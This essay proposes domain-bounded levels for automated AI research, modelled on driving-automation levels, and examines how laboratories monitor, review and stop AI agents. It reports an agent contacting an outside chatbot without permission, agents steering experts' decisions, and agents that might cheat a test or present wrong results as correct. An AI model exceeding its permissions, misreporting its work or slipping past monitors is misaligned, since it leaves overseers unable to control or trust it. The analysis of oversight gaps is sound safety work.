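A car at the roadside has stopped completely, but a laboratory can stop one project and give its chips to another within days. A company that claims to have reached a minimal risk condition should therefore specify what has stopped. If the fault is in infrastructure that the projects share, it remains after the chips are reassigned.

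Stopping is usually less dangerous in research than on a road. If a run uses 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, ten idle hours cost $200,000, but nobody gets hurt. Waiting is also routine. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Companies want fewer people in the process to reduce this waiting. But stopping halfway through a step can do damage, for example when an agent has switched off an old safety monitor and not yet started the new one.

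### Errors that raise no alarm

Suppose an agent rewrites a filter for training data in March, and the new filter wrongly discards most medical text in Portuguese. Every test passes because none covers medical Portuguese. Two other projects adopt the filter in April, and the company releases a model trained with it in June. In August, a hospital in Lisbon complains about bad answers. Nobody can bring the March project to a safe stop, because it ended months ago. The response is more like a product recall than a fallback, because the company has to find every experiment that used the filter and decide which results still hold.

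Chan and colleagues warn that people may find errors introduced by AI harder to notice, and that automated researchers can produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour for people to check. An error that triggers no alert and causes no obvious failure will go uncorrected unless someone looks for it unprompted, as a Level 2 driver does. A laboratory that depends on scheduled audits to find such errors is therefore close to Level 2 in how it handles them, even if its system recovers from every crash by itself.

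### Helping, reviewing and authorising

Under the AL4 rating, a person supervises, corrects and approves the AI's work. The rating combines these three jobs, which a laboratory could give to three different people.

| What the person does | Example | Nearest driving role |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to finish the task | Rewrites a broken data loader | Fallback if the agent stopped and asked; supervision if the person had to notice the problem |
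| Reviews the output | Checks a finished experiment for leaked test questions | Supervision, but after the event |
| Authorises a consequential step | Approves a $50 million training run | None |

A person can also help just by giving the system information, such as the name of a missing file. This is closer to remote assistance, which doesn't change a car's automation level.

Driving has no equivalent of authorisation, since nobody has to approve each turn a robotaxi makes. Some steps in a research project are so expensive or hard to undo that a company wants a named person to answer for them, even if that person adds no technical skill and catches no errors. The closest driving role is the dispatcher, who decides whether a trip happens at all. But a dispatcher can decide before the car moves, while the decision to start a large training run depends on the results of smaller runs earlier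 in the project. A law may also require a person's signature for reasons unrelated to the system's ability.

Pistillo and colleagues similarly separate executing work, reviewing it and making decisions, and use these categories to track what companies have handed to AI. By their account, companies have handed over decision-making the least. OpenAI reports that its people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, it has not yet announced which ones.

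Two laboratories could both report AL4 even if one has agents that need constant repairs and the other has agents that need only a signature before each large run, although the second is much closer to running without people.

### How often agents need help

The best-known figure on how often people help AI agents comes from OpenAI's September 2026 account of how agents are changing its research. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge its researchers' sessions with coding agents and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

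The figure covers only successes, so it is not a share of all attempts. If agents attempt 100 such tasks and 50 succeed, 28 of them with an intervention, the agents have completed 22 of the 100 without help, not 44. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably also removes some of the vaguest assignments, where people may have to step in most.

The figure also counts a session the same whether the researcher named a missing file or rewrote the central algorithm. If most interventions were as minor as naming a file, the agents would be more independent than "over half" suggests.

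### How much people review

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes how its staff review agents for safety. AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent sessions a week. After more AI filtering and summarising, people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues combine these numbers with a later Anthropic post, which puts the flags at one or two in every thousand transcripts. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read about one in every one to two million.

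The estimate covers only dedicated safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so it leaves out researchers who check their own agents' work. Fifty transcripts could be enough if the filters reliably picked out the worst 50. But Anthropic wrote that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps, so outsiders can't tell whether the filters do this.

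When humans review a transcript, they almost always do so within a week. This is soon enough to catch a misleading summary before anyone relies on it, but too late to stop an agent from attacking another computer system. A surge of flags would lengthen the wait. In an example from Pistillo and colleagues, an incident produces 5,000 flags that humans must read, which would take almost two years at 50 a week, though they accept that staff could work faster in an emergency. Waymo's remote workers faced the same kind of backlog during the San Francisco power cut, but the wait was minutes rather than months.

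### Fifteen minutes to notice, hours to stop

An OpenAI incident report from September 2026 describes an agent that contacted an outside chatbot without permission. According to the report, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, a monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and "[t]he run was killed 2.5 hours later".

A fallback works in time only if

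*t*<sub>flag</sub> + *t*<sub>review</sub> + *t*<sub>stop</sub> < *t*<sub>harm</sub>,

where the terms on the left are the delays from action to alert, from alert to review and from review to stop, and *t*<sub>harm</sub> is the time before the fault does lasting damage. If the 2.5 hours began with the review, the left side comes to at most 168 minutes, 150 of them after a person had opened the case. An instant alert would have saved no more than 15 minutes.

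The reviewer was on duty and responded quickly, and so was ready in the sense that applies to a Level 3 driver. The timeline doesn't show why stopping the run then took so long. Staff may have been diagnosing the fault, looking for someone with authority to stop the run, or reluctant to lose the work. The stop was slow by the standard that Pistillo and colleagues infer from company documents, under which reviewers have to dismiss a false alarm quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes.

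The delay is also harder to justify than an equally long handover from a working system. A Level 3 car keeps driving properly while its user gets ready, but in this case the agent that kept running was the source of the problem. A laboratory could pause an agent automatically at every flag and let a person decide whether to resume it. But with 100,000 flags a week and 50 human reviews, AI would have to clear nearly all the pauses. The fallback would then be mostly automatic, as at Level 4, and no more reliable than the AI that cleared the pauses.

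### Whose decision a signature records

Even a person who has to approve every important step may not be making the decision. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make several choices, each with two defensible options. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) gives the example of measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent.

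For each choice, the researchers randomly picked an option for the agent to favour, without telling the analysts. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* ("AI agents can influence experts' judgement"), the agent had to argue for its option without distorting the data and concede if the evidence went against it.

The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of their decisions about method, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Suppose they followed the agent in a share *s* of decisions and chose independently in the rest. Then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.86, so *s* = 0.72, and the agent in effect determined nearly three-quarters of the choices.

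Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. Mediafax adds that 77% of the analysts reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% credited them to AI. Just over half of those who answered a closing survey thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

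Pistillo and colleagues cite the trial as a reason to worry that people will rubber-stamp important decisions. They connect it to a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole on the difference between formal and real authority. A manager may have the right to decide, but whoever prepares the options often determines the result.

The trial is good evidence that the agents influenced the analysts, but weak evidence that the analysts rubber-stamped what the agents proposed. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that all the options were defensible and that the researchers had set up the agents to push one of them. An analyst who accepts a sound argument for a sound method may still be using her own judgement.

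The agent also had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. TecnoAndroid reports that this effect was statistically significant in a simple comparison (*p* = 0.037) but not at the usual threshold in the main model, which adjusted for the analysts' characteristics (*p* = 0.069). Both tests were one-sided, which makes them easier to pass than two-sided tests.

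The agents may have improved the work. Three of the 50 analysts who used an agent made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without one. But those 11 had less experience on average, which could also explain the difference. The trial also doesn't show what the analysts would have done with a bad proposal, which is what a laboratory most needs to know about the person who signs.

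### Can someone who cannot follow the work be a fallback?

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. By that definition, a reviewer who approves work without understanding it provides no oversight. Such a reviewer would also fall short of J3016's standard for a fallback-ready user, who must be able to drive. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) write that researchers already find it challenging to fully understand what today's AI systems produce. They expect more automation to mean fewer outputs that people can read and less time to read them.

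However, people don't need to understand a fault to stop a machine. A train passenger who smells smoke can pull the emergency brake without knowing how the engine works. Under J3016, a person can perform the fallback by bringing the vehicle to a safe stop, and stopping research usually does little harm.

Chan and colleagues themselves describe ways automation could improve oversight. AI systems leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor the systems continuously, which people wouldn't accept for themselves. Chan and colleagues also compare AI to high-level programming languages, which let developers write complex software that does roughly what they intend without writing machine code. A reviewer might likewise understand a project's design and tests without following every line.

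A person who can only stop an automated research system is a real fallback only when there is a warning sign, such as an alert that an agent is misbehaving. She can't protect against a false result that looks like a success, because nothing prompts her to stop the work. After a stop, someone also has to understand the work well enough to decide whether it can safely resume. If a laboratory's staff can stop its research but not repair it, they can reach a safe state but can't finish the project without the system that failed.

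Reviewers who do understand the work may still disagree about it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. The estimated agreement between researchers was 77%, even after they had discussed their disagreements and with only strongly confident judgements included. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, add that a scientist's view of an idea can change, so it is wrong to treat that view as a fixed standard. It can therefore be unclear whether a reviewer who overrules an agent's choice of direction is correcting an error or only expressing a preference.

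### What skill loss does to readiness

A researcher who delegates all her coding doesn't get the practice that a Level 3 driver gets by driving the rest of the trip. Inc. Russia, citing Business Insider, reports that in a survey of 132 engineers and scientists at Anthropic, staff feared losing their deeper skills in writing and checking code. They also asked Claude the questions they used to ask colleagues, which left fewer chances for mentoring.

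OpenAI reports a similar change. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments have seen attendance fall, and one team has stopped holding them. The researchers presumably get faster answers from agents. But the sessions also gave people practice at diagnosing faults, a skill they would need if the agents failed. Neither company's evidence measures skill directly, since OpenAI reports attendance and the other company reports fears.

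Skilled people can also perform worse while an automated aid is working. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. With the aid, the six most skilled readers were significantly less sensitive to difficult cancers. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the study measured reliance on the aid, not skill lost over years, but the result is some evidence against assuming that expertise protects a reviewer from this effect.

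Losing coding skill may matter less than the engineers fear. In a separate study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic found evidence that knowledge of the subject, not coding proficiency, makes people effective with the tool, and that experts recover more easily from errors and misunderstandings. An engineer who forgets how to write a data loader might still be a good fallback if she can recognise an implausible result. But she probably learned to do that by running experiments herself, and newcomers who start with agents may never get that training.

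A laboratory could test readiness by planting problems and counting how many are caught. The US Transportation Security Administration does this with airport screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray feeds. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in agents' work to see how many get past both the monitors and the people. They would also give flawed proposals to those who authorise important steps to see how many they reject. Apollo Research has run similar tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers behind them.

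Reviewers who suspect a test will be more careful than usual, so the results would probably overstate how well they normally catch flaws. Repeating the test every six months would still show whether they were getting worse, as long as the planted flaws became harder to spot at the same rate as the agents' real mistakes.

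## A domain-bounded definition of full research automation, tested on hard cases

J3016 describes a driving feature by giving its level and its operational design domain together. A claim about automated research can take the same form if it names five things:

1. the system, including its version and tools;
2. the task, from what people hand over to what they get back;
3. the domain, such as the length of work, compute and permissions for which the claim holds;
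4. the human role;
5. the fallback, meaning what happens when the system cannot continue and who makes it happen.

On this trial definition, a research task is fully automated *within a domain* if no person performs it, supervises it or backs it up. The system must therefore perform the fallback itself, for example by saving its work and stopping. Research is fully automated *without qualification* only if the designers have also placed no limit on the domain. The system must then be able to take on any problem on which well-equipped teams of specialists could reasonably make progress, though, as at SAE Level 5, it need not succeed at everything.

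The table turns the definition into levels, constructed here to test the idea and not taken from an existing standard. They are labeled R, for research, to distinguish them from SAE's levels and the AL ratings.

| Level | Who does the work | Who watches for errors | Who acts when the system cannot continue | Is the domain limited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | People | People | People | Not applicable |
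| R1 | People, with AI doing some steps | People | People | Yes |
| R2 | AI | People | People | Yes |
| R3 | AI | AI | A person on call | Yes |
| R4: full within a domain | AI | AI | AI | Yes |
| R5: full without qualification | AI | AI | AI | No |

A company might claim that version 3 of its kernel agent takes a request to speed up an existing kernel and returns a tested replacement. The claim covers jobs of up to eight hours on one named chip, without internet access. Nobody writes code, checks the output or stands by. If the agent fails, it restores the old kernel and stops, so this is a claim to R4. If the agent pages an engineer when it gets stuck, the claim drops to R3. If someone has to read each new kernel to make sure the agent hasn't cheated on the timing test, the claim drops to R2, even if they rarely find a problem.

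A level doesn't show how often a system succeeds. An agent that responded to every job by restoring the old kernel and stopping would also be R4, though it would be trivial to write. An R4 claim therefore needs measurements of how often the agent finishes and how often it presents a wrong result as correct.

People may still supply a broad aim, such as a model that makes fewer errors in long calculations, just as a passenger supplies a destination. At R5, the system has to do everything after that, including choosing which questions to study and deciding when to abandon an approach. At R4, people may give the system a much narrower job, but anyone claiming R4 has to state how narrow it is.

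One test for doubtful cases is to imagine sending the person home for the length of the project. If the work would be just as good and failures would still end safely, she was not performing, supervising or backing up the task. A company could actually do this for a random half of its low-risk projects.

### People who only set the direction

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with one another and tried again. Their score was the share of a gap that they closed:

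share = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states, "Direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played."

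This looks like full automation within a very narrow domain: one problem with a score that a computer can calculate. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but both are part of the job they handed over. The system counts as fully automated only if nobody had to check that the agents earned their score honestly. If the project relied on researchers reading through the experiments to check this, the system was at R2.

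The project does not show full automation of safety research. Anthropic adds that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and finding out why would be a new task outside the domain.

Anthropic also describes a possible future in which AI does most of the development work while people "set research directions and judge results". The system could still be at R4 if judging a result means deciding what to do with it. But if it means checking whether the result is true, people are supervising the system, which puts it at R2.

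### A required signature

Suppose a law requires a named employee to sign for every training run above a certain size. In one year, the system proposes 40 runs and she signs 37. She turns down two because the company would rather spend the money elsewhere, and one because she finds test questions in the training data.

The two budget decisions don't affect the level, since a passenger may also decide that a trip costs too much. The third decision corrects an error that the system missed. If the company relies on her to catch such errors, the system is at R2 for planning training runs. If all three refusals had been about money, and the company had not needed her to check the science, the system could be at R4 despite the signature.

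Work can count as fully automated even if it legally can't proceed without a person's signature. J3016 treats legal limits similarly, since a ban on driverless cars doesn't change what a car can do. A claim of full automation should list the signature under the human role, as authorisation, so that a reader can see that the research is automated but still needs a person's permission.

### A monitor who never intervenes

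A research agent is still at R2 if the company relies on an engineer to catch whatever the agent misses, even if she watches it through 1,000 training runs and never has to step in.

A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If failures are independent and the conditions stay the same, 1,000 runs without one are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as

1 − 0.05<sup>1/1000</sup> ≈ 0.3%.

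A lab that does 10,000 runs a year could therefore still have about 30 failures. The company might accept that if each one wastes an hour of chip time, but not if each one could delete a dataset. The agent reaches R4 when it can handle its own failures and the company is willing to send her home.

J3016 would allow a higher rating because it classifies a system by the role its makers intend for the finished product. The trial definition uses the system's current role instead, because people who ask whether AI research is fully automated usually want to know who is doing the work now. The company can still say briefly and accurately that its system is "R2 today, designed for R4".

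If the engineer is there only because an insurer requires it, her presence would cost money but, like the signature, would not change the automation level.

### One AI-led line of research

If AI leads 26% of a lab's work overall, at AL4, including every task in one line of research, that line is still not fully automated, because a person supervises work at AL4. The overall share is irrelevant to whether the line is fully automated.

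Even a line with AL5 on every task might not qualify. If an engineer reads the finished analysis, decides that it is good enough and tells another agent to design the next experiment, she is doing part of the research that no task on the list includes. Small failure rates also add up across a project. If AI completes each of six stages without help 95% of the time, and the stages fail independently, it completes the whole line without help 0.95<sup>6</sup> ≈ 74% of the time, so about one project in four would need a person.

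The company therefore has to test the line as a whole. A line that passes is fully automated within its domain, even if people do everything else in the building.

### Software research without hardware

A system that could do all the software research at a leading lab but couldn't design or build a chip would be at R4 under Toner and colleagues' definition of AI research and development. They include designing and manufacturing better hardware, insofar as it improves AI, so the system's domain would be limited.

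It is fair to define the task as software research, since nobody expects a self-driving car to build roads, and the best software researchers buy their chips too. But the claim then has to include the word "software", because a system that discovers its best design needs a new kind of chip must wait for people to make one or choose a different design.

Repairs are easier to classify. If a server fails and the system moves its job to another machine, the technician who later fixes the broken one is doing maintenance, like a mechanic who fixes a robotaxi after it has parked itself. If the job depends on the technician arriving before the data is lost, she is the fallback, and the system is no higher than R3.

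### Defining automation by speed

Some people would ask how much faster the work goes rather than who does it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress, essentially a sustained doubling of its pace. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the company announced in November 2026 that it may soon meet this threshold.

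METR spent about 11 weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, and estimated that the company's pace had roughly doubled from its March 2024 to October 2025 rate. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3, according to its report as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI").

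Whether this crosses a twofold threshold depends on the baseline. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI accounts for an increase from 1 to 1.8, which falls short. But Anthropic's staff already used some AI in the earlier period, so the factor could well be above 2 compared with a lab that had no AI.

The people closest to the data haven't settled whether the threshold has been crossed either. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that it appeared to have been, based on her reading of the report and the policy. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic replied that AI was speeding up research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", and promised a company analysis of where Anthropic stands against the policy, as ETV Bharat reports.

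Wording matters when an estimate is close to a threshold. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote there that the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

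METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because the redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cover most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

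Research can pass a speed threshold without meeting the trial definition, or the reverse. Suppose researchers spend 60% of their time coding and 40% choosing experiments and interpreting them. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the work takes 0.4 + 0.6/8 = 47.5% as long as before, a 2.1-fold speedup. People still make every important choice and check the code, so nothing is fully automated.

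Anthropic seems to be in a similar position. Its staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by making fully autonomous contributions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, estimates from Anthropic's code output that coding agents alone more than double what its researchers get done. Others at METR disagree, and he assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Anthropic says its eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

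Suppose a 100-day project consists of ten days of human work and 90 days of waiting for training runs. If a system did all the human work instantly, the project would still take 90 days, so it would finish only about 1.1 times as fast. The project would be fully automated, but the speedup would be too small to meet any reasonable speed threshold.

Speed is the better metric for a government that wants to know how long it has to prepare, but it is hard to measure. Infobae reports that Anthropic staff, in informal Slack polls, estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

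### Defining automation by milestone

OpenAI's first milestone was the research intern it announced in September 2026, and its next is a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI claims to be "making strong progress" toward a model that can advance deep learning and alignment.

The intern is an example of a milestone that differs from a level. OpenAI announced it while people were still intervening in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An intern who needs direction and correction may be very useful, but that arrangement is R2. The kernel agent described above could be at R4 and still fail as an intern because it can only speed up kernels.

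The 2028 goal could produce a larger disagreement. Suppose OpenAI's system makes 40 attempts at important research problems, and one produces a major advance without human help. Many people would agree that OpenAI had built an automated researcher, but classifying the system also requires knowing what happened in the other 39 attempts. If the system detected that they had failed and stopped, it might be at R4. If it submitted 39 convincing but wrong papers, and ten people spent a month finding the errors, it was at R2.

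Recursive self-improvement, as Anthropic describes it, is a milestone of the same kind, since it refers to a system *capable* of autonomously designing and developing its own successor. A company could have such a system and still supervise it closely. The level would then describe that supervised arrangement, even though the system had met the milestone because it could do the work without supervision.

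Milestones are easier to forecast and announce, and a single striking result may matter more to the world than a change in staffing. But they work poorly as a trigger for rules unless someone specifies in advance how many attempts count and who judges them, and the term "true automated AI researcher" includes neither detail.

### Defining automation by the absence of people

Pistillo and colleagues use "Handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents. They consider it complete when agents build the next generation of AI and people no longer direct, carry out, review or authorise any of the work. The agents must have both the capability and the authority to do this. They say companies have handed over nearly all the execution, are rapidly handing over review, and expect to finish between 2027 and 2028.

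This rival definition is the closest to R5, but it allows less human involvement. A lab that legally needs a person's signature can never complete Handoff, even if the signer adds nothing to the research. A lab also can't complete it if a director says "make the next model better at mathematics" and then leaves for a year, because she has given direction. Under the trial definition, both labs could still count as having fully automated the work.

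The stricter definition is more useful here for someone worried about losing control of AI. A person whose signature is required only for non-technical reasons can still refuse to sign. She may be the last person able to stop a dangerous project, if she understands enough to know when to refuse.

The trial definition is stricter about failure. Suppose a company removes all its staff from a line of research. The agents do good work and review it competently, but they can't shut down safely when their infrastructure breaks. Humans no longer direct, execute, review or authorise the work. Yet the line isn't at R4, because neither people nor agents perform the fallback, just as removing the driver from a car doesn't automate its fallback.

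### Acceleration before full automation

A definition of full automation can draw attention away from important changes that come before it. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its February models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but objected that the argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

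Anthropic estimates that setting directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If people kept 5% of the work and AI did the other 95% instantly, research would run up to 20 times as fast. Waiting for chips and experiments would lower that figure, perhaps by a lot. But a lab could still work several times as fast as today while people chose every direction, and it would not be at R5 on any reading.

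This objection is correct, and no adjustment to the levels would remove it. A government that waited for R5 before requiring safeguards might act after most of the acceleration had happened. At a steady twofold pace, three calendar years bring six years of progress. Pistillo and colleagues add that loss-of-control risks could begin to appear today, well before any company completes Handoff.

Safeguards should therefore also depend on other measurements, such as speed and the agents' permissions. The trial definition can still settle what a company means by "full". It can also show how much researchers check, which a speed figure leaves out even though a twofold acceleration poses different problems in a lab where researchers check everything than in one where nobody checks anything.

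### Choosing the domain to suit the claim

Almost any system can count as fully automated within some domain if its developers can choose the domain after seeing the results. Suppose a company's agent attempts 1,000 jobs and has a 50% chance of completing each one without help, whatever the type. The company then sorts the jobs into 200 groups of five by language, length and subject. About six groups will have a perfect record by chance, since 200 × 0.5<sup>5</sup> = 6.25. The company could claim full automation in those six domains, even though the agent is unreliable in all of them.

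A boundary can also depend on facts that nobody knows at the time. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic says this isn't a like-for-like comparison, since it picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement. A lab could not define a domain as the moments when researchers are about to go wrong, because staff can't tell in advance which moments those are.

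The obvious remedy is to fix the domain first and then test on new jobs. Someone who doesn't know the outcome must be able to decide whether each job is inside the domain. This would eliminate most of the six lucky groups, since a group that succeeded five times by chance has a 3% chance of doing so again.

It would not stop a company from choosing a domain that is honest but trivial. The company should therefore also report coverage, meaning the share of its research that falls inside the domain. Compare two claims:

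| | Coverage, by working hours | Jobs inside the domain that AI finishes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 2% | 99% |
| Company B | 40% | 70% |

Company A's system is more reliable, but Company B has automated much more of its work. If the jobs are of similar length, Company B has automated 28% of its hours and Company A about 2%. Neither reliability nor coverage is enough by itself. Company A also has to state what the work inside the domain can affect, because that 2% might include the choice of training data for its next model.

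A company that defines its own domain, runs its own test and chooses which results to publish can still get around these rules. Outside evaluators can help only if they keep their access. METR received extensive access, yet Pistillo and colleagues report that a planned check on how much compute Anthropic devotes to safety dropped out of the assessment midway. They also report that a California state agency recommended in November that the law require companies to report automation levels. Companies could evade such a law more easily if they had to report the level without the domain.

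The choice of domain is a serious weakness, but an unqualified claim shares it. A company that announces "automated AI research" without naming a domain has still chosen one and has not disclosed it.

### Racing up the levels

Numbered levels may encourage companies to compete for the highest one. People already extrapolate from the existing numbers towards full automation. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A scale with "full" at the top would encourage more such projections, and some executives would treat them as schedules.

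However, companies have stronger reasons to automate than a label. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push developers to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects. Automating the same amount of work also gives a larger speedup when less human work remains. In a project with 100 days of human work and no other delays, automating the first ten days makes the project about 1.1 times as fast. When only 20 days of human work remain, automating ten of them doubles the speed.

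Replacing the numbers with names would still do some good and take little effort. The main arrangements could be called "supervised", "on call", "unattended within limits" and "unattended without limits". Few people would assume that a lab ought to move from the first to the last, and staff could see from the names what they have to do. For a task whose errors can't be undone, "supervised" may be the best arrangement indefinitely.

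Rules can also push companies to understate their automation. If R4 brought inspections, a company might keep one employee at a screen and report R2. Tesla's ride-hailing service in California similarly has lighter reporting duties because a driver sits at the wheel. METR judged that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though this doesn't show that Anthropic was trying to avoid a rule.

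A regulator could require companies to use the same five-part claim with investors, customers and the government. If a company described its system as unattended in a share prospectus but supervised in a safety filing, it would have to name a difference in task, domain or version, or correct one of the documents.
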